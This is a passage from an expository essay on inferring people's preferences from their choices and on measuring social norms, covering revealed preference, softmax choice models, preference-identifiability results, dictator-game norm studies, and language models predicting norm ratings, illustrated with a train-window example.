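Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, used this test to find out whether generosity is consistent. They had 176 economics students divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous partner under eight budgets, or eleven in the last session. The exchange rates varied, so giving was sometimes cheap and sometimes expensive, and each student knew that one randomly chosen division would be paid out in cash. Only 18 students broke any of the axioms of revealed preference, and most of those would have been consistent after a tiny change to one choice. Three had serious violations, which could be removed only by shrinking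 their budgets by more than 5 per cent. Passing by chance was unlikely. When Andreoni and Miller simulated people who chose at random, 78 per cent violated the axioms with eight budgets and 95 per cent with eleven.

The consistent students behaved very differently from one another. Forty kept everything every time, 25 always equalised the two payoffs, and 11 gave the tokens to whoever would earn more from them. Andreoni and Miller also let students in the last session reduce both people's earnings. For example, a student due $1 while the partner got $13 could cut these amounts to $0.60 and $7.80. Twenty-three per cent had preferences under which having more was not always better, which suggests jealousy or spite. Those preferences were still orderly enough to model.

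GARP therefore tests whether a person's choices are consistent with each other, not whether anybody should accept them. The student who never gave a stranger anything passes, and so does the one who always shared equally. An observer in the compartment can't apply the test after seeing only one choice, because a contradiction requires at least two.

### From a seat to a probability

To get a probability from one choice, the observer needs to assume something about how wishes lead to actions. A common assumption is the softmax choice rule, under which people choose better options more often but not always. If one option is better than another by *d* units of utility, the rule is

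probability of choosing the better option = 1 / (1 + e^(−β*d*)).

The parameter β measures how reliably the person follows their own preferences. Someone with a β of 0 chooses at random, and someone with a very large β almost always picks the option they prefer. Someone with a negative β tends to choose against their own preferences.

Suppose a passenger who minds draughts values the warm seat 2 units more than the airy one, while a passenger who likes fresh air values the airy seat 2 units more. If β is 1, the first kind of passenger takes the warm seat with probability 0.88 and the second kind with probability 0.12. If 40 of 100 passengers mind draughts and 60 like fresh air, about 35 of the first group and 7 of the second take the warm seat. About 35 of the 42 people in warm seats therefore mind draughts, so seeing a passenger take the warm seat raises the observer's probability that they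 mind draughts from 0.4 to 0.83. This calculation uses Bayes's rule to work backwards from a choice to the preferences that might have produced it.

The result depends heavily on β. The last column of this table gives the window position with the highest expected total comfort, assuming the actor could have opened the window fully, opened it an inch or kept it closed.

| β | Takes warm seat if they mind draughts | Takes warm seat if they like air | Probability that they mind draughts | Best position |
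|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.83 | Closed |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.52 | Open an inch |
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.08 | Fully open |

Three observers who saw the same passenger take the same seat, and who started from the same prior, would recommend three different things. Watching the passenger take a warm seat on a second journey would drive them further apart, to 0.97, 0.64 and 0.01. (All this bears on the actor's conduct only if the actor also saw the passenger choose a seat.)

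The formula contains only the product of β and *d*, so the observer can't tell a careless passenger with strong feelings from a careful one with weak feelings. A β of 0.25 with a gap of 2 gives the same probabilities as a β of 1 with a gap of 0.5. Researchers also disagree about what the randomness represents. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares two fields that use nearly the same mathematics to infer preferences. In the economists' version, the person chooses without error but has reasons the observer can't see, such as wanting to sit near the luggage rack. An early Bayesian version from machine learning instead treats the randomness as the person's error.

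An ordinary mistake can have the same effect as a negative β. A passenger who is wrong about which seat is over the heater will reliably take the one they like less. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman list false beliefs among the ways people depart from near-optimal choice, along with poor planning and inconsistency over time, as when somebody repeatedly chooses a small pleasure now over a larger one later. Anger can distort choices too. These departures are systematic, so they don't average out as the observer watches more choices.

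### One behaviour, many explanations

Without further assumptions, the observer cannot learn both β and the preference, however long they watch. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function, which gives what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all of the person's skill, bias and foolishness. They then assume the observer knows the person's policy, meaning exactly what the person would do in every possible situation.

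Even this observer can't rule out any reward function at all. The proof takes one line. For any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and simply produces the observed behaviour. In the compartment, all of these accounts fit the passenger's seat and everything else the passenger will ever do:

- The passenger wants warmth and pursues it fairly sensibly.
- The passenger wants the opposite and pursues it exactly backwards.
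- The passenger wants nothing and acts from fixed habit.
- The passenger wants only to do whatever it is that they do, and succeeds every time.
- The passenger hates whatever they do, and always does what they hate most.

Scientists often prefer the simplest of several theories that fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Any planner and reward that fit the passenger yield the passenger's behaviour after one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", so no such pair can be much simpler than a description of the behaviour itself. A short instruction is also enough to turn a description of the behaviour into any of the last three accounts in the list. For example, it can define a reward function that gives 1 point for every action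 the passenger takes and 0 for any other. These odd accounts are therefore about as simple as any account that fits the behaviour can be.

The backwards account differs from the sensible one only by two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner, so it is about as simple. A rule that favours simplicity might still rank one slightly higher, but that would depend on whether the programming language has a shorter instruction for finding the highest number or the lowest, which has nothing to do with the passenger.

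Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the odd ones, so that a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. One of their supporting examples is an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account must class this effect as a bias, not a taste, and specify why it was stronger for chocolate than for wine. The odd accounts contain no such information. People also disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, and some change their minds when they hear an argument.

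This part of the case is weaker, because it shows that the sensible account is complicated but not that it is more complicated than the shortest program that produces the behaviour. If people really work by pursuing goals with imperfect planning, a description of their goals and planning might itself be the shortest program. The argument also seems to prove too much. A law stating that whatever happened had to happen would "explain" the whole history of the universe, but physicists don't give up on simple laws because of this. Even if the conjecture is false, though, the trouble with the minus signs remains, and it is serious enough for the observer because it concerns whether the draught is a benefit or a harm.

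The same action can make sense under two opposite preferences. Suppose Alice holds a strong poker hand and Bob is betting with great confidence. She calls, which means she pays to see his cards. She may want to win money, and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have inferred from his confidence that he has a stronger one. Armstrong and Mindermann note that looking inside Alice's reasoning could settle which she wants, if an observer knew what each part of it stood for. In practice, an observer would watch how she plays when she knows Bob's cards, but they point out that this also relies on assumptions about how people act on what they know.

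### Whether shared understanding solves the problem

People nevertheless work out what others want all the time, and often agree about it. Armstrong's *Humans interpreting humans* tries to explain how. If someone turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face, nearly everybody, including the attacker, will conclude that the attacker is angry with you. Nearly everybody also thinks that drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans. Armstrong's explanation is that evolution gave people much the same mental machinery for judging one another, which they also use on themselves. On this basis, the essay adds the assumption that one human's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about what those really are.

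This doesn't escape the impossibility result, nor does the essay claim it does. The result rules out inferring preferences from behaviour alone, and the essay adds an assumption. Agreement between people can't establish that the assumption is true, because people with the same machinery would also share its mistakes. If everybody takes a quiet passenger for a contented one, a hundred observers will agree and may all be wrong. The passenger's own testimony is better evidence, but speaking is also behaviour, so using it still requires an assumption, such as that people who say they mind draughts generally do.

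Predicting people successfully also doesn't show that one has understood their wishes. Rawat and Rust mention a model that inferred the preferences of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of their routes in new data. But all the accounts in the list above make identical predictions, so predictive success gives no reason to prefer one over another. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, another essay by Armstrong, distinguishes between treating people as having preferences in order to predict them and doing so in order to find out what would satisfy them. The account that is best for prediction may not be best for satisfying them.

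Stating the assumption still helps an observer judge when to trust it. The observer has good reason to rely on a shared interpretation of a fellow commuter's shivering, but less reason to do so with a stranger from a society whose members explain behaviour differently. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

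The assumption also matters less for judging whether opening the window was appropriate than whether it was good for the passenger. Appropriateness may depend only on what people in that group would have understood from the warm seat and the turned-up collar. If any of them would have taken these as signs that the passenger minds draughts, opening the window anyway was arguably inconsiderate, even if the passenger actually likes fresh air.

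### How people infer preferences in experiments

Experiments can test how far people infer the same preferences from the same choice. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) asked 85 students to order 47 cards, each showing a choice by an imaginary person. About half the students saw choices between bags of different sweets and ordered the cards by how strongly each choice suggested a liking for sweet X. The others saw choices between sets of electric shocks and ordered the cards by how strongly each choice suggested a tolerance for shock X.

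The researchers compared these orderings with a model that works like the seat calculation. It uses a softmax rule with β = 1 and inverts it with Bayes's rule. In their simplest illustration, each sweet is worth either 1 or 2 to the person choosing, and the probability that it is worth 2 is 0.4. If the person picks X over one other sweet, the probability that X is worth 2 rises to 0.51. If they pick X over two others, it rises to 0.56. If every bag contains X, it stays at 0.4, because the person would have got X anyway. The options a person gives up are therefore also evidence of their preferences, and they matter in judging intentions as well.

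The model's ordering of the cards had a correlation of 0.98 with the students' average ordering for sweets and 0.90 for shocks, where 1 means the same order. Jern and colleagues had not adjusted the model to fit these answers. They also tested versions that used only part of the calculation. When the model used only how likely each choice would be for somebody who liked X best, and ignored how likely it was for people in general, the correlation for sweets fell to −0.51. Under that version, taking the only bag on offer would count as strong evidence that someone liked X best.

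A rival theory is that people use rules of thumb, such as counting how many options the person rejected. The researchers built a model from ten such features and tested it on cards it had not been fitted to. It averaged 0.77 for sweets and 0.69 for shocks, against 0.98 and 0.90 for the Bayesian model. A version of the rival model that was less prone to overfitting came much closer for shocks, at 0.88. The researchers also analysed the shock orderings of 39 students, and for 21 of them a single rule of thumb fitted better than the Bayesian model.

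The students also agreed with one another less about shocks. On average, a student's ordering correlated with the group's at 0.90 for sweets, but only 0.76 for shocks. A draught is more like a mild shock than a sweet, at least to someone who minds it. People may therefore agree less in their readings of one another when harm is possible, which is when an observer most needs those readings.

A second experiment, with 160 people online, included a case that earlier theories couldn't settle. Lee takes a bag with sweets X and A, and gives up two bags of two sweets each. Rachel takes a bag with only X, and gives up two bags of one sweet each. Lee gives up more, which suggests a stronger liking for X, but Rachel's bag has nothing else in it to attract her. The model predicts a slightly stronger liking for X in Rachel, and the participants judged the same.

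In a third experiment, 30 people compared choices such as picking a sweet once and picking it repeatedly. They treated repetition as stronger evidence of a preference. Repetition would add no evidence if people always chose what they liked best, so the participants apparently expected others to do so most of the time but not always.

Jern and colleagues regard their model as an example of the "naive utility calculus", a term Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues used in 2016 for the expectation that other people will generally choose what gives them more utility. In the seat example, this is the assumption that β is positive. This expectation seems to develop early, since a nearly identical model had already predicted children's inferences about 11 choices. These experiments are good evidence that people make the assumption, but they can't show that it is correct, because the people on the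 cards were imaginary and there was no fact about whether they liked sweet X. Jern and colleagues also cite research in which people's own attitudes towards political candidates influenced what they thought other voters felt, even when those voters had chosen differently.

### When the evidence can settle the question

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 specify more exactly what the observer would need to add. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that a longer record of the same kind can't distinguish two possibilities that would produce identical records. Suppose one passenger wants warmth and has a β of 1, and another wants air and has a β of −1. They take warm seats equally often, so any method of guessing from their seats must give the same mix of answers for both. The chances of guessing "warmth" and "air" add up to at most 1, so the method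 is wrong at least half the time for at least one of the passengers. The paper notes that other evidence can separate the two, such as a reliable statement by the person, an experiment, or a good reason to exclude one possibility.

Knowing that the passenger chooses sensibly rules out the backwards account, but it doesn't settle what they want. Rawat and Rust show that when people make a series of decisions, we can suppose they also get a bonus for reaching some situation and a suitable penalty for leaving it, and their choices would be the same. A passenger who takes the warm seat may like warmth, or may like being near the door when the train arrives. If the warm seat is always the one by the door, watching more journeys on that train won't reveal which. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that in a fixed environment this kind of ambiguity always remains, as does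 complete ignorance about situations that never arise. It also proves that these are the only things left unknown if people choose by a softmax rule.

Observing the person in a second environment can help. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments are enough to identify rewards up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. For the passenger, the second environment could be a train whose warm seats are far from the doors. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) similarly finds that even unlimited feedback in one environment may not be enough, because feedback can reveal only the differences that the available options let a person express. Adding environments helps only if we already know how the person chooses, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even when we know the person's behaviour in every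 environment.

Money can help to measure how reliably choices reflect preferences. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) estimates each person's β by attaching payments of known size to the options and recording how their choices change. If offering the passenger £2 to take the airy seat hardly changes what they do, their β is low on a scale measured in pounds, and the observer should read less into the original choice. But the method assumes that β is positive. A passenger who took the money might, in principle, dislike money and tend to choose the option they like less. Hardly anybody would take this possibility seriously, which shows how readily people assume that β is positive.

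A passenger may also have chosen badly because finding out about the seats was too much trouble. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) studies people who decide how closely to examine their options before choosing. In its simplest case, researchers can recover the cost of attention and one part of the person's utility without knowing the person's initial beliefs, even if those beliefs were false. They can recover only certain features of another part of utility unless they know those beliefs. An observer who doesn't know what the passenger expected of the two seats has the same limitation.

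Economists have long argued that, with suitable assumptions, people's choices can reveal both what they want and how they fail to get it. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) make this argument while accepting that choices alone are not enough. In an example Rawat and Rust describe, researchers assumed that professional tennis players serve in order to win the game, which let them use the direction of serves to estimate what the players believed about their chances. That assumption is safe in a tennis match, but there is no equally safe assumption about what someone wants from a train seat.

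Researchers can sometimes check such assumptions by asking people about their own standards. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen asked people which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. People whose choices broke a rule they had endorsed could reconsider. Many revised their choices to fit the rule, which suggests that they saw the original choices as mistakes. Unlike the original choices alone, this evidence can distinguish a mistake from an unusual preference, as long as people's reports can be trusted.

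An observer may not need to identify the preference fully. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions remain possible for AI systems when their behaviour only partly reveals their picture of the world. The same approach works for the passenger. If the window can only be fully open or closed, the expected-value rule depends on whether the probability that the passenger minds draughts is above 3/7. Starting from 0.4, the choice of the warm seat raises that probability above 3/7 for any β above about 0.06. The observer therefore doesn't have to decide between a β of 1 and a β of 0.25, and need only assume that the passenger chose a seat slightly better than at random and that the warmth made the difference.

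## Using a shared standard in place of individual preferences

An observer who has not seen either passenger make a choice that reveals their preferences may still know what people on this line think of someone who opens a window without asking. That shared opinion is an injunctive norm. It lets the observer judge the actor without knowing whether the passenger opposite minds draughts. But the observer has to find out what the norm is. Watching people reveals at best what they usually do, which is a descriptive norm, and people who are asked for their opinion may report a personal preference.

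### Paying people to agree

*Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) introduced a method meant to avoid both problems. Raters read about a situation and everything the actor could do, then rate each action as very socially inappropriate, somewhat socially inappropriate, somewhat socially appropriate or very socially appropriate. The experimenter then draws one action at random and pays a bonus ($5 or $10 in the original sessions) to each rater whose rating of that action matches the most common one in the session.

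Suppose a rater loves fresh air and sees nothing wrong with opening a window next to a stranger, but expects most of the other raters to call it "somewhat inappropriate". To earn the bonus, this rater should give that answer too. The other raters have the same incentive, so each is guessing what the others will guess.

This is a coordination game with many solutions. For example, the raters would all collect the bonus if they all ticked the first box every time. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people in such games look for a focal point, an answer that stands out to everyone. Krupka and Weber assume that a shared norm, if one exists, provides that focal point. They left a "neutral" rating off the scale because it could have become a focal point itself.

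Krupka and Weber score the four ratings −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, and average them. Every action gets a score, so the norm is a set of scores across all the options, not a single rule that the actor keeps or breaks. They give the example of arriving five minutes late, which is worse at a funeral than when meeting friends at a bar. In the compartment, raters could score opening the window fully, opening it an inch and leaving it closed, each with and without asking first.

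### Giving and taking the same money

Krupka and Weber tried the method on the dictator game, in which one person, the dictator, decides how to divide money with a recipient who has no say. In their standard version, the dictator starts with $10 and the recipient with nothing, and the dictator can give away any whole number of dollars. In the "bully" version, both start with $5, and the dictator can give or take up to $5. Both versions allow the same eleven final divisions.

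The raters did not play either game. Of the 199, 107 rated the standard version and 92 the bully version. These are some of their average ratings:

| Dictator's and recipient's final money | Standard version | Bully version |
|---|---|---|
| $10 and $0 | −0.80 (give nothing) | −0.90 (take $5) |
| $8 and $2 | −0.44 (give $2) | −0.67 (take $3) |
| $6 and $4 | 0.14 (give $4) | −0.09 (take $1) |
| $5 and $5 | 0.87 (give $5) | 0.93 (leave as is) |
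| $0 and $10 | 0.18 (give $10) | 0.04 (give $5) |

Raters judged it slightly appropriate for a dictator to end up with $6 and the recipient with $4 when the dictator had given $4, but slightly inappropriate when the dictator had taken $1. A ranking of the final amounts can't explain this difference, because the amounts are the same, so the raters were judging the action as well as its result.

Raters agreed much less about excessive generosity. In the standard version, 43 per cent called giving away all $10 very appropriate and 26 per cent called it very inappropriate. There was hardly a norm, even though the average rating of 0.18 was mildly favourable.

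A separate group of 106 students then acted as dictators with real money. If people care about both money and norms, more of them should choose the equal split in the bully version than in the standard one, because every more selfish option is rated lower there. Excluding the few who gave away more than half, 37 per cent chose the equal split in the bully version, compared with 17 per cent in the standard one. Dictators in the bully version were also less likely to leave the recipient with between $1 and $4 (28 per cent against 46 per cent). The ratings help explain why. In the standard version, giving $4 instead of $5 lowers the rating by 0.73, and giving nothing lowers it by another 0.94. In the bully version, taking $1 lowers it by 1.02, and taking the other $4 lowers it by only another 0.81. A dictator who is going to keep more than half therefore has less reason to stop at $6 in the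 bully version.

To measure the trade-off, Krupka and Weber assumed that an action's utility is

*β* × (dictator's money) + *γ* × (appropriateness rating),

and that people choose by a softmax rule. The weights that best fitted the choices were *β* = 0.656 and *γ* = 1.858. Moving from the worst possible rating to the best raises the rating by 2, so it is worth 2*γ*/*β*, or $5.66. That is roughly what the average dictator would give up to do something very appropriate instead of something very inappropriate.

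With these weights, keeping all $10 in the standard version has a utility of 6.56 − 1.49 = 5.07, and the equal split has 3.28 + 1.62 = 4.90. In the bully version, the figures are 4.89 and 5.01, so the equal split has the higher utility. The softmax rule turns these small differences into probabilities, predicting that 19 per cent of all dictators will split equally in the standard version and 27 per cent in the bully version. The actual figures were 15 and 33 per cent. The model correctly predicts an increase, but less than half of the actual one, even though Krupka and Weber fitted the weights to these same choices. However, the actual figures are imprecise because each version had only about fifty dictators.

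Better evidence comes from experiments other researchers had already run. Lazear, Malmendier and Weber let dictators leave with $10 without the recipient learning there was a game. Many dictators left, and average giving fell by about half. Krupka and Weber's raters scored leaving at −0.07 and staying but giving nothing at −0.82, though the recipient gets nothing either way. In an experiment by John List, dictators with $5 gave less when they could also take $1 from the recipient. The raters scored giving nothing at −0.75 without that option and −0.26 with it.

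So the rating of an act depends on what else the actor could have done. The same happens under minimax regret, where adding the option of letting a gale in through the corridor door made the open window acceptable. This dependence looks like a defect in a decision rule, but people's shared standards seem to have it too.

People were willing to give up $5.68 to behave appropriately in the experiment with an exit, but only $2.67 in List's. When Krupka and Weber applied the weights from their own $10 games to List's $5 games, they predicted more fairness than occurred. The method therefore works better for a new set of options than for a new amount of money. Krupka and Weber expect much higher stakes to need different weights too.

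### Choosing not to know

In one of the games they studied, the actor does not know how an action will affect the other person. In an experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang, dictators chose either $6 for themselves and $1 for the recipient, or $5 each. Seventy-four per cent chose the equal division. In another version, dictators saw only their own $6 or $5, but could click a button, at no cost, to find out which choice was better for the recipient. Forty-four per cent didn't click, and almost all of those took the $6. When the hidden amounts were the same as in the first version, only 37 per cent of choices produced the equal division.

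Krupka and Weber (2008) had 115 people rate these choices in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, an earlier version of their work. Taking the $6 scored −0.67 if the dictator had looked and knew that the recipient would get $1, and 0.19 if the dictator had not looked. Raters were divided about the second case. About 10 per cent called it very inappropriate, and about 30 per cent chose each of the other ratings.

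An actor who opens the window without glancing at the passenger opposite is in a similar position. If the same attitude extends to trains, people will judge that actor more leniently than one who saw the passenger's turned-up collar and opened the window anyway. The actor may even have avoided looking in order to be judged more leniently. A measured norm can give an actor a reason to avoid learning what the other person wants.

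### Whether raters agree on the norm or on something else

Raters seem to be judging what is appropriate, not predicting what people do. Krupka and Weber point out that nearly all their raters called the equal split very appropriate, yet most dictators did not choose it. The ratings also predict choices only when combined with the wish for money, which would be odd if they were forecasts of behaviour.

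Raters could also be coordinating on something irrelevant. Fallucchi and Nosenzo (2020), in *The Coordinating Power of Social Norms*, tested this by putting a face next to each rating, from a dark red frown for "very inappropriate" to a dark green smile for "very appropriate". In one version, the dark green smile was bigger than the other faces. In pilot tests with the faces alone, 84 per cent of people said the big smile stood out most, and 88 per cent of another group picked it when paid to match one another, so raters who only wanted the bonus had a clear reason to choose it.

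They then had 773 people rate the standard dictator game. The faces made no significant difference for gifts of up to half the money, but they did for larger gifts. The share of raters who called giving away all $10 very appropriate rose from 37 per cent without faces to 53 per cent with faces of equal size and 52 per cent with the bigger smile. People relied on the smile only when there was no norm to use. This matters for an observer because the situations in which people most want a verdict often lack a clear norm, and a quirk of the questionnaire can then change the answer. Wide disagreement among the ratings is a useful warning sign.

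The bonus may be unnecessary. Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, repeated the comparison of the standard and bully games with 751 people in the United States, using five methods. Some participants did the original task, with or without a bonus. Others, called "evaluators", gave their own view of what was socially appropriate, with no bonus. The rest guessed the evaluators' most common answer, with or without a bonus. All five methods produced lower appropriateness ratings for taking than for giving, and payment made no significant difference to the ratings. With the original method, only 3 of 22 average ratings differed significantly from those of 2013.

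The difference between the games varied with the task. For divisions that left the dictator with more than half, the evaluators rated the bully version 0.43 lower than the standard one, while participants doing the paid coordination task rated it only 0.22 lower. Huffman and colleagues suggest that people who are unsure what others will guess fall back on the amounts of money, which are the same in both games. Confusion may also contribute. Under the original instructions, raters are asked for their opinions but paid for matching other people's ratings. About half of those given the coordination task failed a question about it on their first try, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of the evaluators.

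The evaluators' ratings also fitted the original dictators' choices best, though narrowly. They scored 417.8 on a standard measure of fit where lower is better, against 419.6 for the new coordination ratings. Statisticians usually treat a difference of less than 2 as negligible. The safer conclusion is that asking people works about as well as the coordination method for dividing $10 between strangers, where most people's own view is also the common view. Huffman and colleagues warn that asking may work less well on controversial matters, where people may give the answer that makes them look good.

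### Whose consensus it is

In most of these studies the raters had nothing at stake. The people involved might judge differently, since a dictator who has kept all the money has an obvious reason to call that acceptable. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, had 76 students in Maastricht play the standard dictator game with €10 and then rate it. These students were paid if their rating matched that of someone who had played the same role. Another 38 students rated the game without playing it.

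| | Dictators | Recipients | Bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping everything | −0.86 | −0.84 | −0.81 |
| Splitting equally | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Giving everything away | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.21 |

No difference between the three groups was statistically significant. With 38 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small bias, but dictators' wish to justify themselves evidently did not change their answers much. Erkut and colleagues contrast this with a study by Rustichini and Villeval, who asked players for their personal judgements of fairness before and after playing. Those who had acted against their first judgement tended to revise it to suit what they had done. People seem to find it easier to change their own minds about what is fair than to believe that everybody else has done so.

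For the observer this is encouraging. If the actor and the passenger opposite both say that most people would object to the open window, the observer has some reason to trust them, even though each has an interest in the matter. (Raters also differ in how severe they are, whatever their role.)

The group that raters try to match can matter more than the rater's role. In *When in Rome*, Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022) asked 155 students at an American business school to rate possible tips on a $10 lunch. The students came from 19 countries, and 46 were born outside the United States. Each student rated the tips three times: to match the ratings of another student at the university, to match those of a student born in the same country, and finally to give a personal view.

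The researchers identified the tip each student rated most appropriate. Students born abroad personally favoured tipping 15.6 per cent on average, but put the university's standard at 16.6 per cent. For American-born students, there was no significant difference between personal preference and the perceived standard. Students from countries with lower tips than the United States knew both norms and reported whichever one they were paid to report. The tip they rated most appropriate was about 3 percentage points lower when they were matching compatriots than when they were matching fellow students.

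Krupka and colleagues also compared the answers with travellers' guides, and found a correlation of 0.40 between the students' estimates of their own country's tip and the guides' figures. This is reasonable evidence that the method detects real norms, but the estimated amounts differed noticeably from those in the guides. The guides put the usual tip at zero in China and Singapore, where 20 of the 46 foreign-born students came from, and at 12 per cent in the United States. A gap of 3 points is small compared with that difference. Perhaps students who have lived in America for a while, and are trying to match the answers of others who have too, no longer describe the customs of their birthplace very accurately.

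Results were weaker for punctuality. Students imagined someone arriving early, on time or late to work on an assignment in the library. Their estimates correlated at only 0.15 with the norms the researchers had found for their countries, which could easily have arisen by chance. But this test was cruder, because the researchers could classify most countries only as either more punctual or less punctual than the United States.

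An observer on an international train has to decide whose standard applies before measuring it. The passengers' countries may have different customs about windows, and the regular travellers on that train may have their own. The ratings can show what each group expects, but not which group the actor should have had in mind.

### When people are unsure of the standard

So far, raters have known the norm, but people may be unsure both what is appropriate and what others think is appropriate. *Perceived Social Norms under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2026, preliminary draft dated 21 April) models this uncertainty for situations in which the action is a single number, such as how large a tip to leave or how far to open a window.

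Lin supposes that each situation has an appropriate action, the standard, which nobody observes directly. Everyone starts from the same prior, a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *V*. A large *V* means the situation is unfamiliar or controversial. Each person then receives a private signal *y*, which is the standard plus random noise with variance *E*. The signal might come from a gut feeling or personal experience.

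A person's own best estimate of the standard, given the signal, is their *personal value*. Writing *k* for *V*/(*V* + *E*), Lin's formula is

personal value = (1 − *k*)*μ* + *k* × signal.

So *k* is the weight to give the signal. It is close to 1 when signals are precise compared with the prior, and close to 0 when they are mostly noise.

The *perceived norm* is what the person believes the others' average personal value to be. If each person has seen only their own signal,

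perceived norm = (1 − *k*)*μ* + *k* × personal value.

Suppose the question is how many centimetres to open the train window on a mild day. The prior mean is 10, *V* is 12 and *E* is 4, so *k* is 0.75. One passenger's signal is 18 and another's is 14.

| | First passenger | Second passenger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 18 | 14 | 4 |
| Personal value | 16 | 13 | 3 |
| Perceived norm | 14.5 | 12.25 | 2.25 |

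The passengers disagree less about the norm than about what is right. The first passenger, whose best estimate of the standard is 16, expects the others' signals to average 16 because the noise in them should cancel out. But each of the others will move their estimate a quarter of the way from their signal back towards 10, just as the first passenger did, so their personal values should average 14.5. Anyone with an unusual opinion therefore has reason to think that others' opinions are more conventional.

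The perceived norm changes by only *k* for each unit of personal value, so its variance is *k*² times that of personal values, which here is 0.5625 times. Lin also supposes that people give up some material payoff to stay close to the perceived norm. Their expectations of what others will do then move towards the prior mean again. The model therefore connects injunctive norms with descriptive ones but keeps them distinct.

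The model can also account for groups that misjudge themselves. Suppose the true standard is 16, perhaps because the carriages have become stuffier. Signals then average 16 and personal values 14.5, but perceived norms average only about 13.4. The typical passenger would accept a wider opening than they think others would. The same may have been true of the landlords who were willing to let to unmarried couples but thought that many other landlords were not. If so, a method that pays people to report the perceived norm would record the outdated view.

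This might also help explain why Huffman and colleagues found a smaller gap between giving and taking in the coordination task than among the evaluators. If raters start from a similar prior for both games, whatever makes taking seem worse will affect their own judgement more than their guess about other people's. Lin doesn't test this, and the draft contains no data.

Information about other people has a stronger effect when everyone knows that everyone has it. Suppose passengers learn the average signal of two people who travelled earlier. Each extra centimetre in that average raises a passenger's perceived norm by 0.78 cm if all the passengers were told, but by only 0.45 cm if that passenger alone was told. A public announcement changes both what the passenger thinks is right and what they expect others to think. A notice on the carriage wall should therefore shift the norm more than the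 same message given privately to each passenger.

Lin's assumptions limit where the model applies. Everyone in the model has the same prior, so lasting disagreements between groups with different traditions cannot arise. The bell curve also has a single peak, but raters who split between "very appropriate" and "very inappropriate" over giving away all $10 look more like people with two standards than people with noisy views of one.

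### Asking a language model what people think

Recruiting raters for every dispute over a window is impractical. Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about manners, so they might predict the ratings instead. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues tested this in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (August 2025) by comparing models' predictions with people's average ratings of how appropriate the behaviour was in 555 everyday scenarios.

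The predictions of GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, accounted for 89 per cent of the variance in the average ratings (a correlation of about 0.94). They were closer to the average than any individual participant's ratings. In a second study with newer models, Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer to the average than 98.7 per cent of participants, GPT-5 closer than 97.8 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 closer than 96 per cent. The finding therefore holds for models from three companies, though stronger models have since replaced all four.

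Part of the models' advantage arises because one person's ratings include that person's tastes, moods and mistakes, most of which disappear when hundreds of people's ratings are combined. A person can also know that their own view is far from the average, like the foreign-born students who favoured smaller tips than they thought the university expected. A fairer comparison would pay people to predict the average, much as Krupka and Weber paid people to predict the most common answer. Still, an observer with only their own opinion to go on would often do better to ask a model what most people think.

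The models' errors were systematic and correlated. When one model judged a scenario more harshly than people did, the others tended to do the same. So three models that give the same answer provide much less evidence than three independent opinions would. Averaging people's judgments removes much of what is peculiar to each person, but averaging the models' judgments would not remove the errors they share.

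A predicted average also has the same faults as a measured one. Even if a model correctly predicted an average of 0.18 for giving away all $10, the observer would not learn from it how opinion was split. The observer needs to know both the average and how much people disagree.

### Whether preferences or norms come first

Krupka and Weber treat concern for norms as one more preference. Leibo and colleagues, whose theory of appropriateness the opening section introduced, disagree. They argue that people acquire many of their preferences from the norms around them, so an explanation of what is appropriate can't start from preferences.

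Leibo and colleagues suggest that people usually act by completing a pattern. They ask, in effect, what a person like them does in a situation like this, and draw the answer from everything they have seen, heard and been told. Others then respond with approval or disapproval, which the paper calls sanctions. These range from a smile to a punishment, and people learn from them what to do next time. Sanctioning follows patterns too, which people learn by watching whom others sanction and for what. A norm exists where a group habitually sanctions some behaviour, and another group could have settled on a different habit.

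Some of these norms are explicit, meaning people can put them into words, as on a no-smoking sign. Others are implicit, and people follow them without being able to state them. Few travellers could say exactly how long one may look at a stranger on a train, though most would notice if someone looked too long.

On this account, a passenger may want the window closed because they grew up among people who believed that draughts cause illness and scolded anyone who sat in one. Their dislike of the draught is real, but the custom partly produced it, so a theory that computes the norm from everyone's preferences would be circular. An observer who followed Leibo and colleagues would instead ask what people on this line do about windows and what other passengers frown at.

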